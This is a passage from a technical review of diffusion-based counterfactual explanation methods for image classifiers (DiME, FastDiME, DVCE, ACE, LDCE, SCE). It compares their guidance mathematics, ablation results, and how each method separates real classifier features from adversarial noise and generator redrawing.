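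The class weight involves a similar trade-off. Used alone, a weight of 8 flips 80.1 per cent of the answers, 10 flips 88.0 per cent and 15 flips 97.7 per cent, while the FID worsens from 22.93 to 25.87. Trying the small weight first and raising it only for faces whose answers haven't flipped gives 97.9 per cent and an FID of 22.48. Dhariwal and Nichol found instead that a stronger gradient improved the FID in image generation. Jeanneret and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but they point out that Dhariwal and Nichol start from pure noise, generate a whole image for a category, and compute the gradient differently.

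They explain that too large a gradient damages the picture by adding a kind of noise that the diffusion model was not trained on. The model cannot recognise it as noise and turns it into visible artefacts, which may coincide with patterns that affect the classifier's output. One could not attribute such an artefact to the classifier or the generator alone.

### Which clean image matters

Jeanneret and colleagues also tested whether the nested denoising is worth its cost, by comparing DiME with cheaper variants on a small random set of faces:

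| Source of the gradient | Flip rate | FID | Average pixel difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 8.6% | 53.2 | 0.0492 |
| Noisy image | 19.7% | 50.5 | 0.0454 |
| Original photograph, at every step | 70.0% | 98.9 | 0.0624 |
| Fully denoised image (DiME) | 97.9% | 50.2 | 0.0430 |

Without guidance, the classifier changes its answer for about one face in twelve, because the generator has redrawn the face and the new version happens to fall on the other side of the decision boundary. Taking gradients at the noisy image raises this rate by only eleven percentage points. In practice, then, a classifier trained on clean photographs provides hardly any useful guidance for noisy ones.

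The gradient computed on the original photograph is free of noise, but it doesn't reflect the changes made in earlier steps. It pushes the same pixels in the same direction sixty times, which is probably why the FID almost doubles. DiME computes its gradient on a clean image that includes the edits so far, which raises the flip rate from 70.0 to 97.9 per cent and brings the FID back down.

Unguided redrawing changes the photograph's pixels by 0.0492 on average, more than DiME does with the classifier switched on, a result that Jeanneret and colleagues do not discuss. The perceptual and pixel losses in DiME presumably limit some of this redrawing. Much of the pixel change in a DiME counterfactual could therefore have occurred without any classifier. The classifier's share may still be concentrated in the mouth, since an average does not show location. But someone who subtracts the original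 from the counterfactual and reads every difference as a feature that the classifier uses will attribute much of the generator's work to the classifier. Comparing the counterfactual with an unguided run that uses the same random noise would give a rough idea of which changes come from the classifier.

Another variant stops the guidance as soon as the classifier assigns the denoised image to the target class. It flips 97.3 per cent of the predictions, nearly as many as the full DiME method, but the average probability of the target class is only 0.65, compared with 0.92. Jeanneret and colleagues find such images hard to interpret because they contain features of both classes. In this experiment, the images also differ more from the originals in their pixels (0.0467) than DiME's do. This weakens an argument that could be made for early stopping, that an image just across the decision boundary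 is closer to the smallest sufficient change.

### Different noise, different counterfactuals

DiME uses random noise, so running it five times on one photograph gives five counterfactuals. Jeanneret and colleagues found that the average LPIPS distance between them, including failed attempts, was 0.213. The figure was 0.044 for DiVE, whose loss includes a term to keep its explanations apart, and 0.086 for a variant of DiVE. DiME's flip rate stayed between 97.6 and 98.2 per cent across random seeds.

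LPIPS measures any perceptible difference between two pictures, so the diversity that DiME seems to achieve without extra work may be irrelevant to the classifier. If one run gives the woman slightly different hair from another, the score rises, even though the classifier may not respond to hair. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *MaskDiME*, arguing that changes to irrelevant background inflate DiME's score. Their method, which confines edits to the regions where the classifier's gradient is strongest, scores 0.0395 on the same measure, less than a fifth of DiME's 0.2139. DiME's score is therefore mostly evidence of how freely the generator redraws, and it does not establish that the five pictures show five different reasons for the decision.

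### One step instead of sixty

The nested denoising produces a random clean image. There is a much cheaper way to get the average of all possible clean images, using a result known as Tweedie's formula. The probability of a noisy image is an integral over the clean images that could have produced it:

p(x_t) = ∫ p(x_0) · N(x_t; √ᾱ_t · x_0, (1 − ᾱ_t) · I) dx_0

Take the gradient with respect to x_t. Differentiating the Gaussian multiplies it by −(x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_0)/(1 − ᾱ_t). Dividing by p(x_t) then turns the integral into an average over clean images, given the noisy one:

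∇ log p(x_t) = −(x_t − √ᾱ_t · E[x_0 | x_t]) / (1 − ᾱ_t)

Solving for the average gives Tweedie's formula:

E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + (1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

The diffusion model already supplies the gradient on the right, as −ε_θ(x_t, t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t). Substituting it gives the clean-image estimate x̂_0. Rearranging the mixing formula gives the same estimate, but the derivation also shows that x̂_0 is the mean of all the photographs that could have produced the noisy image x_t, rather than a guess at one particular photograph, and that computing it takes only one network call.

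Augustin and colleagues feed this estimate to the classifier in DVCE, a method they built for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, use it to replace the nested runs in DiME, and call the result FastDiME. The computation DiME needs grows with the square of the number of steps, while FastDiME's grows linearly. For 1,000 CelebA faces on one graphics card, DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes. FastDiME took 36 minutes without a mask to limit where the image may change, and 46 minutes with one. The reported speedup of up to 20 times therefore applies to the version without the mask, and the full method is about 16 times faster than DiME.

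The disadvantage is that a mean of many faces is blurred. Where the possible mouths differ, the estimate shows a smear between them. The classifier gives the two faces behind the noise probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12, or log-odds of about 4 and −2. If the log-odds changed linearly from one picture to the other, the classifier would give the blend log-odds of 1, or a probability of 0.73. The correct value is the average of the two probabilities, 0.55. *A Score-based Generative Solver for PDE-constrained Inverse Problems with Complex Priors* (2024) calls this kind of difference the Jensen gap. A real classifier is not linear, so its output for a blurred mouth could be even further off.

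DiME's samples and the one-step estimate are therefore wrong in different ways. A single sample can be far from the average, but the errors are random and may cancel over many steps. The estimate isn't random, so its error can persist from one step to the next. That error shrinks as the noise level falls, because fewer photographs remain possible, and reaches zero when there is no noise. But the important changes come early. In the sequences that Jeanneret and colleagues show, the clean images change most at around steps 48 and 36 and very little towards the end.

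Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the early estimates are blurred, but say their main concern is shortcuts such as pacemakers, which are small, local and less sensitive to blur. They also see an advantage in using the mean, because in a two-dimensional toy problem FastDiME moved a point into the target class faster than DiME, whose random samples made the gradients noisy. However, the mean of a cluster of points in a plane may itself be a plausible point, which is not generally true of the mean of a set of faces.

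The evidence on real photographs is mixed. In Weng and colleagues' experiment on the "smile" attribute, FastDiME flipped 99.0 per cent of the answers, compared with 97.2 per cent for DiME, but its FID was somewhat worse (4.18 against 3.17). Guo and colleagues got a far worse result in what looks like a similar test. When they replaced DiME's nested denoising with the one-step estimate and used no mask, the flip rate fell to 55.2 per cent and the FID rose to 95.76. Multiplying all the gradients by 8 raised the flip rate to 100 per cent, but the FID was still 15.94 and the pictures had visible artefacts. FastDiME's reported scores come from the version with a mask, which restores the original outside the edited region from the middle of the run onwards, and this may account for much of the difference. If so, the one-step estimate is good enough to steer the edit, but a mask is needed to limit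 unwanted changes to the rest of the picture.

At high noise levels, the estimate also magnifies mistakes in the predicted noise. For this reason, *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) predicts that this kind of guidance will start to fool the classifier, without producing the target class, at lower strengths than guidance with a network that predicts the clean image directly. Starting the denoising partway avoids the worst of this. Under the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the formula multiplies an error in the predicted noise by about 1.2 at DiME's starting level, but by more than 150 at pure noise. *FiRe* avoids the choice between slow nested runs and blurred estimates by training a separate network that predicts the clean image in one step.

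### The way back from the clean image

DVCE and FastDiME use the same estimate, but DVCE differentiates through the denoising network, while FastDiME skips the network and uses the gradient at the clean image as a substitute. Skipping the network saves time and memory. GMD, a comparison method that does go back through it, took 1 hour and 46 minutes for the same 1,000 faces and needed more than twice as much memory as FastDiME.

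The shortcut loses information, however. Differentiating Tweedie's formula once more gives

∂x̂_0/∂x_t = (√ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)) · Cov(x_0 | x_t)

where Cov(x_0 | x_t) is the covariance of the clean images that could lie behind x_t. This is close to the matrix that Kim and colleagues use to stretch a gradient along the data manifold. Take again the two features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and suppose they are Gaussian. At DiME's starting noise level, the exact derivative is 0.63 for the first feature and about 0.0001 for the second. It therefore almost removes the faint texture from the gradient. The factor 1/√ᾱ_t is 1.6 for both features and removes nothing. In DiME, which uses this factor, the job of suppressing unrealistic changes falls entirely to the denoising steps that follow.

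| Method | Clean image for the classifier | Way back to the noisy image | Starting step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | One random, fully denoised sample | Factor 1/√ᾱ_t | 60 of 200 |
| DVCE | One-step estimate | Through the denoising network | 100 of 200 |
| FastDiME, on CelebA | One-step estimate | Gradient at the clean image as a substitute | 60 of 200 |

DVCE's later starting point leaves less of the photograph intact. With the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the noise would outweigh the image by more than three to one. Turning one animal into another requires larger changes than closing a mouth, so the extra freedom makes sense, but it also lets the generator determine more of the edit. Augustin and colleagues object to GANs trained with class labels, so they use a diffusion model trained without labels. The generator can still complete a few stripes into a zebra because it has learned which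 patterns go together.

### How far this is from exact sampling

One can write down what an ideal method would do. It would draw images from the distribution

q(x′) ∝ p(x′) · p(y′ | x′)^a · exp(−b · d(x, x′))

whose factors stand for realism, the target class and closeness to the original, with a and b as their weights. If a method really sampled from q, a feature that appeared in four out of five counterfactuals would probably be common among all the realistic, close images of the target class. DiME, DVCE and FastDiME do not support this inference, because each of them departs from exact sampling in several places.

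The shifted Gaussian in each guided step is a good approximation only when the steps are small. DiME makes the steps larger by reducing their number from 500 to 200. Augustin and colleagues concede that the approximation's accuracy is hard to verify once the guidance includes a classifier and a distance term, and that its effect on the result is unclear.

The method also uses a single clean image in place of the average over all possible ones. This affects the distance term as well as the class term, because the distance from the original to a blurred mean is not the same as the mean distance to the possible photographs.

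The weights are a further departure, because researchers set them by hand. Augustin and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the distance weight. For example, they turned a lynx into a cheetah with Blended Diffusion, an editing method they adapted for comparison. As they raised the distance weight from 100 to 500 and then to 1,000, the classifier's confidence in "cheetah" fell from 0.67 to 0.38 and then rose to 0.77. DVCE instead scales the class and distance gradients to the same length before applying fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.15, so the same settings work across images and classifiers. But the pull towards the target class no longer weakens when the classifier's confidence in that class is already high, and in general no fixed distribution q has gradients of this form.

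Even a simple guidance scale does not correspond to one consistent target. With a = 10, the exact value for the noisy image of the hidden mouth would be the average of 0.98¹⁰ and 0.12¹⁰, or about 0.41. Guidance instead averages 0.98 and 0.12 first and then takes the tenth power, which gives 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.003.

Finally, all three methods begin with a noised copy of the original photograph, whereas an exact sampler would begin with a noised sample from q. Starting from the photograph keeps the result close to it, an effect the formula does not describe. DiME also raises the class weight until the classifier's answer flips, which adds a selection effect because different faces end up with different weights.

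Sequential Monte Carlo methods, such as the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, give better approximations. They run many candidates in parallel and reweight them to correct for errors in the guidance. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* describes them as theoretically well founded, though they too use Tweedie's estimate to compute the weights. Probably no efficient method works in every case. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, cites a proof for the related problem of reconstructing data from noisy measurements. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which cryptography depends), then some distributions are easy to sample with a diffusion model, but sampling them subject to the measurements takes more than polynomial time, even approximately. This worst-case result does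 not show that the problem is hard for faces.

A classifier's gradient may not be meaningful even on a clean image, which is the more pressing concern for an explanation. Augustin and colleagues tried guiding the denoising with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, a Swin transformer, by applying it to the estimated clean image and differentiating through the denoising network. The classifier became 99 per cent confident that a photograph of a ladybug showed a weevil, although the picture had hardly changed.

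## Keeping the result from being an adversarial example

The picture that the Swin transformer labelled "weevil" was still a realistic photograph of a ladybug, and a diffusion model can ensure only that a picture is realistic. In the ideal distribution q, an almost unchanged ladybug scores high on realism and closeness to the original, and if it fools the classifier, it also scores high on class probability. None of these three factors measures what a person sees in the picture.

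The noise that fools the classifier ought to lower the realism factor slightly, and at high noise levels the denoising network removes most of it from the gradient. The network removes less as the image gets cleaner. At DiME's starting level, the exact derivative of the clean-image estimate almost removed the faint texture in the two-feature example, but at the last step of the schedule of Ho and colleagues, it leaves half of the texture's gradient. The guided steps are small by then, but they could still add adversarial noise, which doesn't have to be large.

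Guidance with an ordinary classifier can also fail outright. When Augustin and colleagues tried to turn a ringlet butterfly into a monarch with the same Swin transformer, the picture again hardly changed, and the classifier's confidence reached only 0.47. DiME visibly edited faces using an ordinary classifier's gradient, so this kind of guidance can work, but not reliably. Later methods therefore correct the gradient before it changes the image. The correction has to come from something other than the classifier under study, and that source also influences what the picture shows.

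### A cone around the classifier's gradient

DVCE takes its correction from a robust classifier. Each guided step shifts the mean μ_t of the denoising step by

Σ_t · ‖μ_t‖ · (0.1 · g_c/‖g_c‖ − 0.15 · g_d/‖g_d‖)

where g_c is the gradient for the target class and g_d the gradient of the pixel distance from the original. The factor ‖μ_t‖ ties the size of the push to the size of the image's own pixel values. The starting level matters too. In one example, which turns a Siamese cat into an Egyptian cat, starting a quarter of the way through the noise gave a confidence of only 0.76, compared with 0.99 from DVCE's usual halfway point. None of this helped with the ladybug, because an adversarial gradient still points in an adversarial direction after normalisation.

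For an ordinary classifier, Augustin and colleagues therefore replace g_c. Let v be the gradient of the classifier under study and w the gradient of a robust classifier for the same target class, both scaled to length 1. Picture v as an arrow, and around it a cone whose surface makes an angle of 30° with the arrow. If w lies inside the cone, DVCE uses w as it is. If w lies outside, DVCE swings it towards v, in the plane that contains both arrows, until it reaches the surface of the cone. The new direction is

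u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w⊥

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v, again scaled to length 1.

Moving along u still raises the target score of the classifier under study. Since w⊥ is perpendicular to v, the product u·v is just cos 30°, or 0.87. A small step along u therefore raises the score by 87 per cent of what an equally long step along v would achieve. (The formula for the projection reverses the sign of u if v and w are more than 120° apart, but gradients of images rarely disagree that much.)

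This guarantee covers the score but not the visible part of the step. In the two-feature example, the gradient of the score x₁ + 10 · x₂ is (0.10, 0.995) when scaled to length 1, while that of the robust version is about (1.00, 0.01). The cone projection combines them into (0.58, 0.81). The step now changes the mouth, x₁, substantially, and about 85 per cent of that change comes from the robust classifier. If the classifier under study ignored the mouth, v would be (0, 1) and the projection would give about (0.50, 0.87). The score would rise only because of the faint texture, but the visible change would be in the mouth, so a viewer would conclude that the mouth matters to the classifier.

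Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, present evidence that something like this happens. They measured the angle between the two gradients while DVCE edited 100 images. It was larger than 60° in about 97.7 per cent of cases, so DVCE almost always has to project. They also ran DVCE with the robust classifier alone and got pictures that look much like the full method's. They conclude that one cannot attribute DVCE's changes solely to the classifier under study. The angles are weak evidence by themselves, because any two unrelated directions in a space of 196,608 pixel values are almost perpendicular. The similar pictures are better evidence, although they are selected examples.

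In Augustin and colleagues' own experiments, edits made with cones of 15° or less often showed no features of the target class, which suggests that the visible features depend on the robust classifier. Replacing that classifier with either of two others changed the images about as little as changing the random seed did. But all three classifiers had the same kind of robust training, so they may have learned similar features for each class.

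One observation supports DVCE. When the robust classifier is itself under study, its counterfactuals for "Granny Smith" apples contain lettering. Those for the Swin transformer and ConvNeXt, another ordinary network, do not, even though the same robust classifier helps to produce them. The classifier under study can apparently keep out a feature that the robust one would have added. Measuring how often this happens requires classifiers whose behavior is known in advance, and a later section describes tests with such classifiers.

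Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with the older search that uses a robust classifier and no generator, and with Blended Diffusion. They calculated FID on edits from one half of the ImageNet classes into the other half, so that a method could not earn a good score by leaving photographs unchanged. (Unedited photographs score 41.5 on this test.) They also asked 20 machine-learning researchers, none of whom worked on counterfactuals, to rate 44 of the edits:

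| Method | FID | Mean confidence in target class | Meaningful | Realistic | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 17.6 | 0.932 | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% |
| Robust classifier without generator | 25.6 | 0.945 | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 27.9 | 0.825 | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

The participants found Blended Diffusion's pictures the most realistic, although it had the worst FID. Augustin and colleagues explain that a picture could count as realistic whether or not it showed the target class. For example, Blended Diffusion was supposed to turn a photograph of a siamang, a kind of gibbon, into one of a gorilla, but left it practically unchanged. Eighty per cent of the participants called the result realistic, and 20 per cent called it meaningful.

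All three methods were explaining a robust classifier in this comparison, so DVCE ran without the cone projection. The results are therefore evidence for the normalised gradients and the diffusion model, but not for the projection. For ordinary classifiers, Augustin and colleagues provide example images. The projection increases DVCE's running time for six images from three minutes to five. It also requires a robust classifier for the same classes, which a hospital with its own X-ray classifier would first have to train.

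### An attack that has to survive noise

The group that developed DiME found a way to do without the second classifier. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start from an ordinary adversarial attack and put a diffusion model in front of the classifier as a filter. Let F(x′) be the image that results from adding a moderate amount of noise to x′ and then denoising it completely. Their method, ACE, looks for the x′ that minimises

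L_class(f(F(x′)), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

It does so in 50 rounds of the following steps:

1. Add fresh noise to the current image, up to step 5 of 50.
2. Remove it again in five denoising steps.
3. Give the clean result to the classifier and compute the loss.
4. Trace the gradient back through all five denoising steps to the image as it was before the noise.
5. Change every pixel by a small amount according to the sign of its gradient.

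The output is the filtered image from the last round. A final inpainting stage then restores the original photograph wherever the two hardly differ.

DiME adds noise once and then steers the noisy image, whereas ACE adds new noise to a clean image in every round. This noise is about forty times larger than a change of one brightness level in an 8-bit picture, so it hides a faint pattern, and the denoising network replaces the pattern with fine detail of its own. A pattern that works only with one particular draw of noise also fails in the next round, because the noise is new. The changes that survive are therefore mostly coarse enough to see.

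Five steps are few enough to compute the exact gradient, which DiME had to approximate. The low noise level also limits how much the generator can redraw the face. Under the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the photograph has three times the weight of the noise, whereas in DiME the noise has slightly more weight than the photograph.

The search explains the combination of filter and classifier, which is more robust than the classifier alone. Jeanneret and colleagues limit the difference between the two by choosing a noise level at which the classifier gives the filtered photograph the same label as the original. They count a counterfactual as a success only if it changes the classifier's label.

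On the CelebA smile task, ACE had an FID of 1.27 and changed 2.94 attributes on average, compared with 3.17 and 3.72 for DiME. At least 95 per cent of its attempts on faces and traffic scenes succeeded. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that ACE's FID is better partly because it leaves some pixels unchanged. ACE needs about 500 passes through the diffusion model for each explanation, less than a third as many as DiME.

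ImageNet was harder. They tested three pairs of similar classes, with two ways of measuring the distance from the original:

| Pair | Flip rate, sum of absolute pixel differences | Flip rate, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 47% | 81% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 77% | 95% |
| Egyptian cat and Persian cat | 85% | 97% |

The filter does not remove everything adversarial. In an ablation, Jeanneret and colleagues put the finished faces through the diffusion model once more, without inpainting. With the same shortened denoising schedule as in the attack, 99.97 per cent of the smile counterfactuals kept their new label. With the full schedule, 93.4 per cent did. They expected a drop, because they had computed the attack through the shortened schedule. Still, about one in fifteen of the label changes depended on the denoising schedule, a technical detail of the filter that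 has nothing to do with smiles.

A change can also be visible without being realistic. For a classifier that decides whether a car should drive on or slow down, ACE painted the colours of traffic lights onto buildings. This is informative about the classifier, but real streets don't look like that. On ImageNet, the more common problem seems to be that the changes are barely visible. Schrodi, Farid and colleagues find, in a later version of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, that ACE changes the photographs so little that it is hard to tell which features mattered.

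The best evidence that ACE's edits are more than adversarial noise comes from photographs of real people. Many of its "old" counterfactuals of young faces had a frown, so Jeanneret and colleagues photographed a person before and after frowning, in the same surroundings, and the classifier's prediction changed from young to old. ACE's "smiling" counterfactuals often had high cheekbones and red cheeks. The classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence. There are only a few of these photographs, but no generator was involved in making them, so the effect must come from the classifier.

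### Keeping only what the generator agrees with

LDCE, the method of Farid and colleagues, uses a latent diffusion model, which adds and removes noise in a small grid of autoencoder codes instead of in the pixels. Compression alone does not keep out adversarial noise. When Farid and colleagues followed the classifier's gradient in the autoencoder's codes without the diffusion model, they got only imperceptible, adversarial changes.

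With the diffusion model, the edits became visible and 98.4 per cent of them flipped the answer of ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. But the pictures were still blurry and unrealistic. LDCE's remedy is to compare the classifier's gradient with a second opinion. It comes from the diffusion model, which, as in classifier-free guidance, predicts the noise once with the target class as a prompt and once without. The difference estimates the gradient of log p(y′ | z_t), where z_t is the noisy grid of codes. The classifier's gradient estimates the same thing. At each step, LDCE computes both:

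a = −√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(y′ | x̂_0), from the classifier under study

b = ε_θ(z_t, t, y′) − ε_θ(z_t, t), from the diffusion model

The minus sign is needed because the sampler subtracts predicted noise. LDCE then measures the angle between a and b in each grid cell. It keeps a where the angle is at most 45° or 50° (the settings for ImageNet) and sets it to zero elsewhere. Finally, it scales the result to a fixed length, so the cells it kept receive the whole push.

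In this formula, the diffusion model's direction b determines where the classifier's gradient may act but adds nothing of its own to the guidance term. Schrodi and colleagues see this as the advantage over the robust classifier in DVCE. However, the diffusion model still redraws the image at every step, and the decoder fills in the fine detail.

The filter can also let gradients through by chance. In Stable Diffusion, the model behind the text-prompted version of LDCE, each cell of the grid contains only four numbers, so a gradient pointing in a random direction would come within 50° of b in about one cell in eight.

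Schrodi and colleagues report the following results for ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Version of LDCE | FID without the filter | FID with it | Flip rate without the filter | Flip rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model with class labels | 21.7 | 14.0 | 98.4% | 83.1% |
| Diffusion model with text prompts | 38.0 | 21.0 | 98.5% | 84.4% |

The filter makes the pictures much more realistic but lowers the flip rate by about 15 percentage points. Some of the lost flips were probably adversarial, so losing them is an improvement. Others may have relied on features that the classifier really uses but the diffusion model does not associate with the class. The flip rate does not show how many of the lost flips were of each kind.

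Comparisons with other methods are less certain. DVCE has an FID of 15.1 and a flip rate of 99.6 per cent in the same table, but had 23.9 and 84.0 per cent in the first version of the paper. LDCE is faster, though. Farid and colleagues needed 156 seconds to generate four counterfactuals with it, compared with 210 seconds for four with DVCE and 184 seconds for one with ACE.

The filter may suppress the features that a user most needs to see. Suppose an X-ray classifier has learned to recognise a hospital's tag instead of the disease. Prompting a diffusion model with the name of the disease would not normally make it draw a tag, so in most cells the model's direction will not match the classifier's gradient, and LDCE will discard the evidence of the tag's influence. Schrodi and colleagues concede that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal, and suggest generating several counterfactuals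 because a feature missing from one may appear in another. That helps if the suppression varies with the random noise, but it helps less if the diffusion model does not associate the feature with the class.

They do report one success with a spurious feature. In counterfactuals for a classifier of young and old faces, glasses appeared on people being made to look older and disappeared from those being made to look younger. They checked this by editing 100 portraits with a separate image editor. Adding glasses to young people moved the classifier's output by 7.6 per cent towards "old", and removing them from old people moved it by 8.7 per cent towards "young". However, they had set the angle for faces to 90°, which lets through half of all random gradients. A diffusion model trained on photographs from the internet probably also associates glasses with age. The example therefore does not show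 that the filter would let through a shortcut the generator had not learned.

LDCE has also helped to find classifiers' mistakes. ResNet-50 had labelled some bald eagles as kites, and the counterfactuals that corrected the label gave the birds white heads, which young bald eagles don't have. The diffusion model could have added the white heads because it had learned to associate them with bald eagles, so Schrodi and colleagues tested the classifier on 50 photographs from the internet of bald eagles without white heads. It got 88 per cent of them wrong. After they retrained its last layer on half of the photographs, the error rate on the other half fell by 40 per cent.

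Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, also avoid using a robust classifier. They choose the region to modify with a saliency method, then prune the adversarial gradient of the classifier under study and combine the attack with latent diffusion.

### Adversarial changes among realistic images

ACE and LDCE try to keep out changes that lead away from realistic images. Bender and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a classifier's output can also fluctuate from one realistic image to the next. A made-up example shows what they mean. Imagine a series of realistic photographs of one face, numbered from t = 0 for a broad grin to t = 1 for closed lips, and a classifier with the score

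s(t) = 0.5 − t + 0.5 · cos(20πt)

where a positive score means "smiling". The first two terms are the general trend, which reaches zero at t = 0.5, when the mouth is half closed. The cosine adds a ripple. At t = 0.05, the score is already −0.05, so the classifier answers "not smiling" although the woman is still grinning. A search for the nearest realistic face with a different answer would stop about there, and a diffusion model would do nothing to prevent it.

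The gradient is also misleading, because the ripple is up to 31 times as steep as the trend. But averaging the score over a window of 0.1, the length of one ripple, cancels the cosine and leaves 0.5 − t, which changes sign at the half-closed mouth.

Bender and colleagues' method, the smooth counterfactual explorer or SCE, is built on this kind of averaging. Averaging the gradient over all neighbouring images would take too much computation, so they train a copy of the classifier to give the same answers on altered inputs, including adversarial images and blends of two photographs. They also soften the training labels and give the copy smoother activation functions. The search then repeats these steps:

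1. Add noise to the current image, denoise it, and compute the copy's gradient through the denoising, much as in ACE.
2. Change the image along this gradient.
3. Undo any change of a kind that an earlier counterfactual for the same photograph already contains. Bender and colleagues call this the lock.
4. Restore the original pixels outside the region of the main changes.
5. Stop as soon as the original classifier, and not just the copy, changes its answer.

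The copy serves the same purpose as DVCE's robust classifier, but it is trained on the outputs of the classifier under study. If that classifier responds to a hospital tag, the copy should learn to respond to it too. However, training on adversarial images reduces the weight of faint patterns in the copy, as it did in the two-feature example, so SCE's images will probably leave out such patterns even where the original classifier depends on them.

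Bender and colleagues tested the parts of SCE by removing them one at a time. They used an artificial dataset in which each image shows a square on a plain background. The images vary only in the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The correct label depends on the square's brightness, but in the training images the background is usually bright when the square is, and the classifier has learned to rely on the background.

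| Version | Flip rate | Flips that a second copy repeats | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 95.5 |
| Without the smoothed copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 37.0 |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 74.8 |
| Without the restoring of pixels and the penalty on pixel changes | 100.0% | 93.6% | 6.5 |
| Without the lock | 98.0% | 89.0% | 7.4 |

The second column of figures gives the results of a test for adversarial examples. Bender and colleagues train another copy of the classifier from a different random start and count how many of the flips also occur in that copy. A pattern that exploits the exact weights of one network should not work on another. The test somewhat favours SCE, because SCE's search already uses a copy of the classifier.

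Without the smoothed copy, the flip rate falls from 100 to 2 per cent, so on this dataset the search depends almost entirely on the smoothing. This is not quite what the argument about realistic adversarial examples predicts. If the search were producing ripples, there should be many flips that the second copy doesn't repeat, but there are hardly any flips, presumably because the search gets stuck, and 2 per cent is too few to judge their quality. Removing the diffusion model gives a clearer result. Fewer than half of the flips then carry over to the second copy, so a smoothed gradient alone does not keep out adversarial examples. Bender and colleagues report this ablation only for the squares, which vary in four ways, and real photographs vary in far more.

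The lock matters mainly for diversity, measured by comparing the directions in which two counterfactuals differ from the original. Replacing the lock with different random seeds, the usual way to get several counterfactuals from a diffusion model, lowered the diversity score from 95.5 to 7.4. On CelebA, the lock led SCE to change a smiling face to "not smiling" in two ways. One covers the smile with heavy make-up, and the other draws a black outline around the face but leaves the smile unchanged. By Freiesleben's definition, the second picture is an adversarial example even though the change is easy to see, because the person is still smiling.

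## Keeping the change small and in the right place

A counterfactual can show the target class clearly and still be hard to interpret if other parts of the image have also changed. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a jay that an earlier method turned into a bulbul, another songbird. The method changed the bird's head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. The classifier's prediction flipped, but a viewer cannot tell which change was responsible.

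### Why the whole picture changes

Partial noising disturbs every pixel, whether or not it matters to the classifier. How well a detail survives depends largely on its size, because noise averages out over large areas. At DiME's starting level, the noise in a single pixel outweighs the image (0.78 against 0.63). Averaged over 100 cheek pixels of nearly the same colour, the noise is only a tenth as strong, so the denoising network can recover the colour. Averaged over a four-pixel necklace link, the noise is still half as strong, and the network cannot reliably recover the link. This is probably why DiME preserves the pose but redraws pendants. Diffusion models also often draw hands wrongly, as Sobieski and colleagues mention.

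DiME's loss includes a term that penalises differences from the original image. Jeanneret and colleagues kept its weight small so that it would not harm the pictures. The term also compares the original with the noisy image rather than with a clean one. For a pixel of value 0.5, the difference at the starting noise level is −0.19 + 0.78ε, where ε is the added noise. This difference is positive about 41 per cent of the time before any editing, so the penalty at first pushes pixels up or down almost at random.

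ACE applies its penalty at a different point, measuring the distance between x′ and the photograph before the filter adds and removes noise. If x′ is identical to the photograph, the penalty is zero, even if the filter then changes the hairstyle, as Jeanneret and colleagues found it can. Raising the penalty's weight would not solve the problem in either method, because a pixel penalty is the same for closing the mouth as for an equally large change to the hair, whereas a mask can treat the two differently.

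### Masks from the difference image

ACE's final stage derives its mask from the edit itself. It measures how much each pixel has changed, spreads the large values to neighbouring pixels, and keeps everything above a threshold. Simply pasting the masked part of the edit onto the photograph could leave visible seams. ACE therefore uses RePaint, an inpainting procedure, which adds noise to both pictures and combines them before every denoising step:

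m · x_t + (1 − m) · x_t^orig

Here m is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, x_t is the noisy edit, and x_t^orig is the original image with the same amount of noise. The network denoises the combination as one picture, so it can fit the edit to its surroundings. In Jeanneret and colleagues' ablation, this stage lowered the average number of changed attributes from 3.48 to 2.94 for "smile" and from 3.76 to 2.94 for "age".

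Weng and colleagues object that the classifier's answer could flip back because no classifier guides the inpainting. This seems rare, since the flip rate went from 99.82 to 99.86 per cent for "smile" and from 99.55 to 99.35 per cent for "age". Luu and colleagues raise a more serious objection. The threshold selects whatever changed most, so if the generator has redrawn the hair more strongly than the mouth, the mask keeps the new hair.

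FastDiME builds its mask during the edit. At each step, it thresholds the difference between the clean-image estimate and the original, then restores the original outside the mask. The early estimates are blurred and differ from the photograph at every edge, so FastDiME starts masking only midway through the run, when the generator has already redrawn much of the picture.

Weng and colleagues also tried running the procedure twice, keeping a mask from the first run fixed in the second. This lowered the number of changed attributes for "smile" from 3.12 to 3.06, or to 2.91 when the first run also used masks. The time for 1,000 faces rose from 46 minutes to 78 and 91, respectively. The improvement is small, perhaps because a difference mask does not confine the edit tightly. Guo and colleagues plotted the updates to one face under such a mask and found them scattered across the image, almost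 as they were without a mask.

### Regions fixed before the edit

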